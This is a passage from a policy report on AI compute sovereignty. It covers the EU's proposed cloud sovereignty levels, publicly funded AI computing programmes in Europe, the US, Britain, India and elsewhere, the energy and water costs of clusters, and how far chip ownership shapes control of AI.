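| 1 | A provider set up in the EU, with machines and data there | The provider, then a national authority | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and support in the EU too; a foreign-owned provider must show that its owner's government can't get the data or disrupt the service | Independent auditors, then a national authority | 20% |
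| 3 | Staff with EU citizenship and no foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | The same | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the company, without exceptions, or of the software it depends on | The same | 1% |

The shares are estimates, and the true ones will depend on how governments classify their own work. The 1% figure comes from the Commission, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. The two middle figures come from the answer options in a poll by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, which gave about 30% for levels 2 to 4 and about 10% for levels 3 and 4.

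Even level 1 would keep out Chinese-owned providers. It would require a foreign-owned company to guarantee that its home country's laws don't oblige it to report software flaws to the government before attackers are known to have exploited them. China has such a law. American providers could meet level 1 with their existing cloud regions.

Level 2 is harder to predict. An American provider would have to show auditors that the United States can't get its customers' data, which Microsoft's legal director in France has said he couldn't guarantee. If the auditors accept encryption with keys that only the customer holds, American companies can probably meet the requirement for stored files. For AI training, the auditors would also have to decide whether protected hardware is good enough.

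At level 3, auditors would examine shareholders, voting rights, vetoes and any influence through commercial links. S3NS might pass if the auditors decided that its reliance on Google's software did not give Google control of the company. It would also have to submit the important foreign software to source code audits and have a plan for replacing it. At level 4 it would fail, because Google decides how the software develops. Some European providers could also struggle at level 4, because they rely on open-source projects such as Kubernetes, which Google created and American companies still contribute to heavily.

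The levels don't cover hardware. A cloud that runs on Nvidia chips could reach level 4, even though an American export order could stop the provider from buying more. If the Commission had included chips, it might have found no qualifying provider.

### From risk assessment to purchase

Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each government would have to list the public activities that use cloud services and help to preserve public order. It would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity based on how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state got it or the service stopped. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a choice. All other public bodies would buy at level 1.

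DigiD, the Dutch login for tax and health services, shows how this might work. Suppose the Dutch government puts DigiD at level 3, and Solvinity, the Dutch company that runs its servers, passes an audit for that level. If an American company then bought Solvinity, as Kyndryl tried to, Solvinity would have to report the change. It would lose its level 3 status unless the Commission had approved the United States, and the government might then have to move DigiD to another provider. The bill allows up to 12 months for moves that a risk assessment requires. Dutch officials could rely on these rules instead of blocking the sale.

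A buyer could ignore the levels if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. A buyer of innovative cloud or AI services would also have to give some credit to bidders that help build a European industry. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* puts the maximum credit at 15 points out of 120, so it could decide only close contests.

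### Where the bill stands

Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, the two members of the European Parliament who lead on the bill, presented their draft changes on 11 November. They fear "label shopping", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Under the Commission's text, a provider applies to the authority in the country where it has its main office, so it could put that office wherever the authority was most lenient. Other countries could object, and the Commission would settle disputes.

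Solier and van Lanschot want a common EU list instead of separate national choices. It would put critical health information, social security and tax records at level 3, and classified information, defence and intelligence at level 4. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, they would also extend the risk assessments to private companies in critical sectors such as energy and transport, and cut the migration period to six months. Their list would probably push the share of purchasing at level 3 well above 9%.

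The Council's draft takes the opposite approach on one point, excluding defence and national security entirely. Parliamentary committees were due to debate the draft on 1 December, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. The EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027. Most of it would apply a year after it entered into force, so public bodies would probably not have to change providers before 2029.

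### What it would cost

Sovereign services cost more than ordinary ones, partly because a separate cloud needs its own staff and machines and has fewer customers to pay for them. Stanford HAI calls them more expensive and complicated to run but doesn't say how much more they cost. Public buyers would also pay to move their systems, which the Commission estimates could cost between €620 million and €4 billion over three years from 2030, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Rewriting one customer's software might cost $375,000, and at that price the estimate would cover roughly 1,900 to 12,000 moves.

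The Parliament's draft would allow six months, which is barely enough for such a rewrite. European providers told Berro and Ersen that migrations take a long time and that few interested customers end up moving. Even so, demand is growing. T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT company, says that demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

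### The objections

Foreign companies and their governments object most strongly. The European Parliament's researchers report that several groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the bill discriminatory, and in a November cable, Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose such rules. Levels 3 and 4 do judge a company by its owner's country, however well it protects its customers. The Commission considers the owner's country because it determines which government can give the company orders. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the CLOUD Act currently makes level 3 very difficult for American companies. But about 90% of public purchasing would remain open to those that can pass the level 2 audits.

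techUK, a British industry association, estimates that the bill would cost the British economy £19.55 billion to £22.34 billion over five years. It assumes that British companies lose public contracts at levels 3 and 4, and adds 10% for effects on private customers. That comes to around £4 billion a year, or about two-fifths of everything that British customers spent on cloud services in 2024. It is hard to see how British companies could lose so much from a tenth of the EU's public cloud purchasing, in a market that American companies dominate. The estimate may include much more than cloud services. Britain could also avoid most of the loss if the Commission approved it for level 3. One condition is that the country can't make its companies enforce sanctions that EU or national law doesn't recognise, so the Commission would have to look closely at British sanctions law.

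Connect Europe (2026), which represents European telecoms operators, supports the bill but wants proportionate sovereignty rules. It also fears that a few large companies could crowd out smaller ones in the zones where data centres would get faster permits. CISPE, whose members would gain from strict rules, praises levels 3 and 4 in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) but complains of loopholes for subcontractors. The bill's text partly supports this complaint. Most of the criteria apply only to subcontractors that contract directly with the provider, so a European subcontractor might pass some work to a foreign company. The rules on technical support, however, apply to the whole subcontracting chain.

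The European think tank Open Future has the opposite worry. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Warso and Irion (2026) argue that the bill is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. About 70% of public activities would stay at level 1 without a risk assessment, and level 2 would leave room for the hyperscalers' sovereign products. A town that wanted a stricter level for its own records might not be allowed to demand one, because the article simply requires such bodies to use level 1 services, even though the Commission's explanation calls level 1 a minimum.

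A rough calculation supports Open Future. The Commission wants European providers to double their share of the European market from 15% to 30%. If public bodies account for a fifth of cloud spending, levels 3 and 4 would cover 2% of the market. Winning all of that from American companies would raise European providers' share to 17%, and winning everything at level 2 as well would raise it to only 21%. The rest of the increase would have to come from level 1 or from private companies, where the bill does little to help them.

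The bill also leaves a gap on AI training. Levels 2 to 4 bar foreign-operated AI systems from learning from data generated by "using" the service, such as logs. Warso and Irion point out that the ban doesn't explicitly cover files that customers upload, and that nothing expressly stops a provider from training its own AI on them within the EU. The list of evidence for auditors is broader and includes contract terms that bar providers from repurposing any data they process. Parliament could remove the doubt by moving that wording into the criteria.

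Stanford HAI researchers reviewed public information on the main sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. They concluded that these offers give governments real control over where data stays and who operates the machines, but often change how governments depend on the companies without ending that dependence. A country that buys Nvidia's complete "AI factory", for example, may no longer need a hyperscaler, but it would have to rewrite much of its code to use another company's chips. OpenAI decided on its own to shelve its British data centre project, which had been part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

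Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the researchers is a consultant to Google, which makes their criticism of the products more believable. Their advice that governments should accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the funders better, although governments have little choice for now because other chips are scarce. The researchers also recommend open-source AI, which would reduce dependence on model developers but not on chipmakers.

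## Publicly funded computing for AI

A sovereign cloud changes who controls the machines but adds few AI chips to a country's supply. Governments can also pay for chips and share time on them, mostly among researchers and small companies that can't afford commercial prices.

### How many chips a university researcher can use

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. One in ten had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a turn on their university's machines, and longer before conference deadlines. A professor at a small American college had four consumer graphics cards in a desktop computer.

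The survey is small and old, and its organisers recruited respondents through social media and word of mouth, so people with too few chips may have been more likely to answer. Other evidence also suggests a shortage. Australian universities have 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users of their research computers, or about one for every three users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025).

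Four A100s have the peak speed of about 1.25 H100s. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for research and training. Even if it had 10,000 researchers, which is surely too many, that half would have come to about 87 H100-equivalents each, or 70 times as much as the typical academic's four A100s.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In a larger survey of more than 500 American AI researchers, most worried more about finding skilled people and data than about chips. The exceptions were those who already used a lot of compute and wanted more. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) compared the number of GPUs reported in 13,921 papers on language technology with how often other researchers cited those papers. Papers that used more GPUs tended to get more citations, but the number of GPUs explained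 little of the difference in citations.

These findings miss the questions people don't take up because they lack the resources to answer them. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its success to a new training objective, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Universities are a natural place for such experiments, but each one requires training several models from scratch. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from a university that year.

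### How to get time on a public machine

The main public owner of supercomputers in Europe is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a partnership of the EU, national governments and companies. It buys the machines, and local centres run them. For example, it will own the new AI machine at Vienna's technical university, and an Austrian operator will run it. EuroHPC JU allocates between 35% and 50% of the time on its machines, and the host countries control the rest.

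Its 19 "AI factories" combine a supercomputer with staff who help start-ups and researchers to use it. In January 2026, Axner (2026) listed ten that were still waiting for new machines. Small companies can use the factories for free, and IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) sets out three routes for them:

| Route | GPU-hours | Length | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
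| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000–2.4 million | 3–12 months | About two weeks after a cut-off date |

A German start-up repeating the Kenyan hospital's training job would need 2,688 chip-hours, so the smallest grant would cover it and save about $12,700. The hospital can't apply, because applicants have to be in the EU or in a country that takes part in EU programmes. The start-up that needs 1,000 H100s for thirty days, or 720,000 chip-hours, could apply for a Large Scale grant worth about $2 million at neocloud prices, but it would have to persuade reviewers that its project deserved the computing time.

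The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It has no computers of its own. The National Science Foundation (NSF) matches approved projects with government supercomputers, or with chips and cloud credits from more than 25 companies, so there is no single chip count. Allen and Taufer count about 900 research teams and educators as users over two and a half years.

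In 2023 a government task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for a permanent version, but Congress has not passed a law to create one. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The NSF has also announced $100 million for up to ten regional hubs. That money pays for coordination and training, and the states, universities and companies in each hub must supply the computers.

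American researchers can also apply to an older NSF programme, ACCESS, which approves small requests quickly and reviews large ones competitively. The country's most research-intensive universities supplied about 71% of the users of these national machines from 2014 to 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time. That partly reflects where the researchers work. But Allen and Taufer point out that applying takes time and staff, which richer universities have more of, so they can have an advantage even when the machines are free to use.

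The largest machine in Britain's AI Research Resource, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it, and the University of Bristol runs it. The resource also includes Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge with 1,024 Intel chips. In 2025 the entry route offered up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and the government planned to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

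India subsidises time on privately owned machines instead of building its own. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) counts 34,381 GPUs at 14 cloud companies, which approved users can rent for 65 rupees (about $0.78) an hour. Neocloud customers paid $2.74 an hour in October. A further tender adds 3,850 GPUs and 1,050 of Google's TPUs, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). The whole IndiaAI Mission, which also pays for datasets and models, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion).

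The mission supports 12 model developers. One of them, Sarvam AI, trained its two main models on 4,096 H100s, or 12% of the 34,381 chips, so a few large projects can use much of the supply. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that only Sarvam had published test results in several areas. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge what the subsidy has achieved for most of the other developers.

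Canada's C$2 billion strategy from 2024 pays for public supercomputers and private data centres. It includes a C$300 million fund that refunds small companies up to two-thirds of their computing bills from Canadian cloud providers and half of those from foreign ones.

Africa and Latin America have much less. Syed and colleagues put the number of GPUs in Africa, including private ones, at roughly 15,000. Nvidia's older figure was about 80, so the two counts must cover different kinds of chip as well as different dates. The UN's development agency has opened small computing centres in Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa, and 49 African countries have endorsed a $60 billion AI fund, though their endorsement does not ensure that the money will be raised. Brazil announced a plan in 2024 that includes a supercomputer meant to rank among the world's five fastest. In Chile, the University of Tarapacá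 has a cluster of 96 H200s for projects such as Latam-GPT.

### Europe's seven gigafactories

The EU's larger plan is for seven AI gigafactories. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), groups of companies and public bodies would raise at least €4–5 billion per site and build and run the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU and national governments would then buy computing time from them for five years. The EU's payments can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match those payments.

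Four medium sites would start with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and three large ones with at least 40,000. A second phase would expand the medium sites to 75,000 each and the large ones to 100,000. The EU has committed €1 billion to the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed.

The public would get a small share of the computing time. A large site with 40,000 chips would offer about 1.75 billion chip-hours over five years. The EU and the host countries would together spend €400 million on computing time there in the first phase. Even at €2 per chip-hour, which is below October's market price, this would buy 200 million chip-hours, or 11% of the total. The rest would go to commercial customers. These may include American hyperscalers, which could run their part of a site without meeting the tender's sovereignty conditions.

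Companies initially submitted 77 proposals for 60 locations, but the bidding has been delayed repeatedly. Bids for the medium sites are now due on 4 February 2027. The deadline for the large ones has moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Commissioner Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable and said governments had asked for time to arrange their share of the money.

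Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that bidders doubt whether enough European companies want to rent chips to train their own models. Bidders also dislike a rule that they read as splitting capacity equally between training and inference, since they expect 70% of demand to be for inference. The complaint about the split looks weaker, because the rule covers only the time that public bodies buy at the medium sites, divides that time between development tools and ready-made AI services, and can be changed in later contracts. The doubt about demand is more serious, because commercial customers would have to pay for most of each site.

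### Public machines against one company's fleet

JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich, is Europe's fastest supercomputer and ranked fifth in the world in November 2026. EuroHPC JU estimates that it has around 24,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares the largest public programmes with OpenAI's 1,743,000 at the end of 2025. It also includes Solstice, which the US Department of Energy announced with Nvidia and Oracle in October 2025.

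| Programme | Arithmetic | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips × 1 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC JU's estimate | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| IndiaAI Mission | 34,381 + 3,850 GPUs, counting each as an H100 | 38,200 | 2.2% |
| Gigafactories, first phase | 4 × 25,000 + 3 × 40,000 | 220,000 | 13% |
| Solstice, as announced | 100,000 Blackwell chips × 2.5 | 250,000 | 14% |
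| Gigafactories, second phase | 4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 | 600,000 | 34% |

The Indian figure is rough because the programme mixes older and newer chips. The first three rows add up to about 4% of OpenAI's fleet. The gigafactories would narrow the gap, but OpenAI is adding chips in the meantime. Builders have up to 18 months after signing to get the gigafactories running, so most would probably open in 2028 or later.

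### What public computing can and can't do

A few thousand GPU-hours can make a large difference to a university group. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that, with careful tuning, four A100s could train a language model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days instead of 41. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same chips, too long for most projects, but only 32 days on eight H100s. The H100 run would use 6,144 GPU-hours, which fits easily into a Fast Lane grant.

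Larger public grants have produced complete models. In 2022 a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters covering 46 human languages. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, which they trained on public machines with text in more than 1,000 languages. Public money probably adds most here, because companies have little commercial reason to serve many of those languages. Britain also uses public computing for testing, and gives its AI Security Institute, which looks for dangerous abilities in companies' models, priority on the AI Research Resource.

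The largest training runs are out of reach for users of publicly funded computing. Syed and colleagues give 25,000 GPUs running for 90 days, or 54 million GPU-hours, as an example of a leading developer's training run. That is 22 times the largest AI factory grant. JUPITER could complete such a run only by excluding all other users for more than three months, while OpenAI would need about 1.4% of its fleet.

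Public grants of computing time are also temporary. A start-up can use an AI factory to train a model for at most a year, and then has to find chips to serve its customers. Most will rent them from a commercial cloud, so public computing can help a company start without making it independent of commercial providers.

### Where the money goes

Critics say that these programmes return public money to the companies whose dominance they are meant to reduce. This is largely true of chips, since JUPITER, Isambard-AI and Sarvam's cluster all use Nvidia's. Before opening the gigafactory tender, the European Commission signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The tender requires European-controlled software within four years of opening but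 only encourages European chips.

These sums are small for the sellers, though. The EU has committed €1 billion to the gigafactories, and governments have committed the same. Together that would be about 2% of Nvidia's data centre equipment sales in its latest quarter, and Europe would spread it over five years. Nvidia would lose little if these purchases stopped, so they give Europe little bargaining power.

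Cloud providers gain less when the public owns the machines. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100 GPUs cost under $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000. A university that keeps its machine busy can therefore save a lot, even after running costs. India's subsidies go first to local cloud companies, such as Yotta, which runs Sarvam's cluster.

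Canada's public money went more directly to a foreign company. The government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, which used the support to buy capacity in an Ontario data centre run by the American neocloud CoreWeave. In NAIRR, companies donate resources instead of selling them. Nvidia pledged $30 million in contributions and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Like the credits that providers offer start-ups, these donations get users accustomed to the donor's tools, but they also gave hundreds of teams access to chips that Congress had not paid for.

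### Compute as a commons

Public ownership leaves open who decides how to share the time. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, proposes treating computing power as a commons, a resource that its users govern together, and counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as early examples. The idea comes from Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics for studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that villagers had managed for generations. She found that the lasting ones shared eight features:

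1. Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take also contribute.
3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. Monitors answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts their right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller groups within larger ones.

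An hour of computing time that one team uses is unavailable to everyone else, but sharing chips lets teams run larger jobs. Working alone, ten universities with 100 chips each can run jobs on at most 100 chips. If they put the chips in one place, each could use all 1,000 for a tenth of the year.

But unlike fish, computing time can't be left for later, and chips age even when idle, so overuse is less of a danger than idle machines and members who won't pay for replacements. Existing programmes also lack the third feature. Governments and the European Commission set EuroHPC's rules, and researchers apply under them without a vote. The NSF's regional hubs could come closer, because their members contribute machines and so have a reason to insist on a say. A commons could make the sharing fairer, but it would not increase the total amount of public computing, which is too small for the largest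 training runs.

### Power and water in poorer countries

For a poorer country, buying the chips is only part of the cost. Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 H100s in four countries. The cluster and its cooling would need about 2.35 megawatts in a building of ordinary efficiency. The table covers a year of continuous use with evaporative cooling.

| | Carbon dioxide, tonnes | Water, million litres |
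|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 14,330 | 32.0 |
| India | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| Kenya | 1,964 | 13.7 |

Kenya does best because about 90% of its electricity comes from geothermal, hydropower, wind and other clean sources. The same cluster would emit 412 tonnes in Sweden, one thirty-fifth of what it would emit in Bangladesh. Bangladesh's draft AI policy would nevertheless require health and financial data to stay in the country, so training on that data would have to use the country's gas- and coal-fired grid. The policy doesn't address where the water would come from or how an unreliable grid would carry the load.

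These estimates use national averages and may understate Kenya's emissions, because a new data centre adds to demand, and the power stations that meet the extra demand may be dirtier than average. Water use is less alarming than Syed and colleagues suggest, at least for one cluster. It uses 34 million litres a year, about as much as 190 residents of the Emirates, who each use more than 500 litres a day. Immersion cooling, which puts the chips in a bath of liquid, would cut the cluster's water use by 98%.

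Water use matters more for very large data centres. The Emirates plan a campus of up to five gigawatts, and if all of it used evaporative cooling, it would need about 73 billion litres of water a year, as much as 400,000 residents use. Much of the country's drinking water comes from desalination, which takes a lot of energy. In sub-Saharan Africa, where 600 million people lack electricity, data centres compete with residents more for power than for water.

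Syed and colleagues therefore advise poorer countries to share regional data centres and to adapt small models instead of training large ones. Their case for small models is strong. The training run they use as an example, from a leading developer, takes about 40,000 times as much energy as tuning a small model on eight GPUs for a week. On the same assumptions, the Kenyan hospital's two-week job, if run in Kenya, would use about 3.4 megawatt-hours of energy before cooling, consume about 4,000 litres of water and emit roughly 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

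## Whether control of infrastructure gives control of AI

Public supercomputers such as JUPITER and Isambard-AI have a few per cent of the computing power OpenAI uses, so most countries will keep depending on private owners of chips. Many officials and investors think those owners will therefore control AI. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in December 2025 that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it" (quoted in Yew and colleagues' comparison of AI with oil). Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI alone will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*.

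The general claim is that whoever owns the chips and holds the data will decide who builds advanced AI and who profits from it. For that to be true, the owners must have enough of both to keep rivals from building good models, and the models other people can get must be poor substitutes. Developers who rent chips must also need the owners more than the owners need them, and places without chips must get little out of AI.

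### Who can build the best models

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, but they don't use most of it to build leading models. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) probably had under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Its September estimates for these developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running at the time, and the developers had 38% of them. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and their share was 51%. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that they had under half.

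The rest ran smaller developers' models, recommendation systems, video generators and biology software, among other things. A newcomer with money could in principle outbid some of those users, though long contracts tie up much of the supply. Few outside the United States and China have tried at the largest scale. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, shows that these two countries account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models.

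Owning chips and data doesn't guarantee a good model, either. Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips and has no social network to supply data, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Meta was behind, although it owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and holds the posts of billions of people.

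Developers now fight most over the output of the leading models. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture. Whoever is right, the developer of the strongest model can block this kind of copying, even if it owns no servers.

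*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that an American advantage of about 16 times in training compute implies a lead of roughly 13 months, and that distillation cuts this lead by about half. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each adds equally to the 13 months, a doubling of compute adds about three months. A lead of this length is valuable in business or war, but it delays rivals without shutting them out.

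### Could two companies end up with most of it?

Patel bases his forecast on new capacity. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts this year, 50 next year and 70 in 2028, and Anthropic and OpenAI to take half of the additions by the end of 2027. Each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, so half of the newest chips would outperform everything already installed.

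Epoch AI gives a simpler illustration. Suppose two developers together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years, and after five it is 0.20 × (4/3)⁵, or 84%, which Epoch AI gives as about 80%.

Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, and its effect on everyone else shows why. All other users could still expand their compute by 175% in the first year, but by only 28% in the fifth, because the two leaders would be taking almost every new chip. Google, Amazon and Meta, which own a large part of the world's chips and have their own plans for them, would have to accept this. In a sixth year, the two leaders would need more chips than the world had.

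Money is another limit. Once the leaders had used up the spare share, they could keep quadrupling only if spending on chips and data centres more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending has recently grown that fast. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now invest more than their operations bring in, which Google had never done before in its 22 years as a public company. They can't keep doubling their spending for long without borrowing from lenders who expect AI revenue to keep up.

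So far the trend points towards consolidation. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). The comparison is loose because spending and capacity are different measures. The two companies' share looks likely to rise over the next year or two, but it looks doubtful that it will reach 80% within five years.

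### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the main alternative to renting a leading developer's model. Raschka measured how far behind they are by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

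Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at about four months early in the year, using a different index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Chinese models could soon trail by up to nine months. On the third index it cites, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, though that index had just adopted new tests on which Chinese models do worse. All of these measures compare released models. Developers may have stronger private ones, so the real gap is probably larger.

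For much ordinary work, a gap of a few months hardly matters. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. They also warn that tests go out of date, so one set of tests can't measure the gap over several years. The gap matters more for hacking, where a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models.

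Running the best open models takes a lot of hardware. Alibaba publishes one with 2.4 trillion parameters, which takes up 2,400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, a common compressed format. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 30 of them, or 32 in practice, because servers usually hold eight. At October's neocloud price of $2.74 per chip per hour, renting 32 for a year would cost about $770,000. The eight chips that the Kenyan hospital rents in Frankfurt would hold about a quarter of the model. Alibaba's version with 27 billion parameters fits on a single chip, but it scores 20 on the index where Kimi scores 47.

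Licences may be another obstacle. Alibaba limits commercial use of its large model, and Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are stricter than for its predecessor, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. In July the White House also hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models. Within a week, 235 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

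A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't depend on its cloud provider for it, but serving a whole population takes many more chips. OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for inference and had around a billion users, which is about 870 H100-equivalents per million users. At that rate, serving ten million Kenyans would take 8,700, nearly three-quarters of the 12,000 chips that Cassava is installing in five countries. A smaller model would need fewer, and OpenAI's figure includes heavy business use, but a country would still have to buy or rent thousands of chips.

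It would also depend on someone continuing to publish good models. Moonshot trains on rented chips, mostly abroad, so the American rule of November 2026 directly threatens the supply of its models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that if the company loses all overseas compute, it expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, and that chips available in China could not fill the gap. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo calling 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can't, control of Nvidia's chips will have slowed the release of open models that many other countries rely on.

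### Who depends on whom

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, depends heavily on cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models to their own customers, and these sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The providers kept about 16 cents of every dollar in 2025, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

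Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) puts all its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of sales if each quarter matches the third quarter's $16.8 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. A fall in demand would therefore hurt Anthropic before it hurt the owners of the chips.

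The owners have a lot to lose as well. Amazon gained $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares rose in value, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google and Amazon would struggle to find another tenant willing to sign for $110 billion. Their investments give them little say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors.

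Anthropic and its cloud providers cannot easily leave each other, which protects Anthropic from sudden refusals of service more than any contract term does. A start-up with a $2 million bill has no comparable leverage over its provider. The cloud companies in turn depend on the Taiwanese factory that makes most advanced chips, which Anthropic says has at times been unable to meet demand.

### Who uses AI and who earns from it

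Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI tool. It bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and the latest figures from EFE's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

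| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
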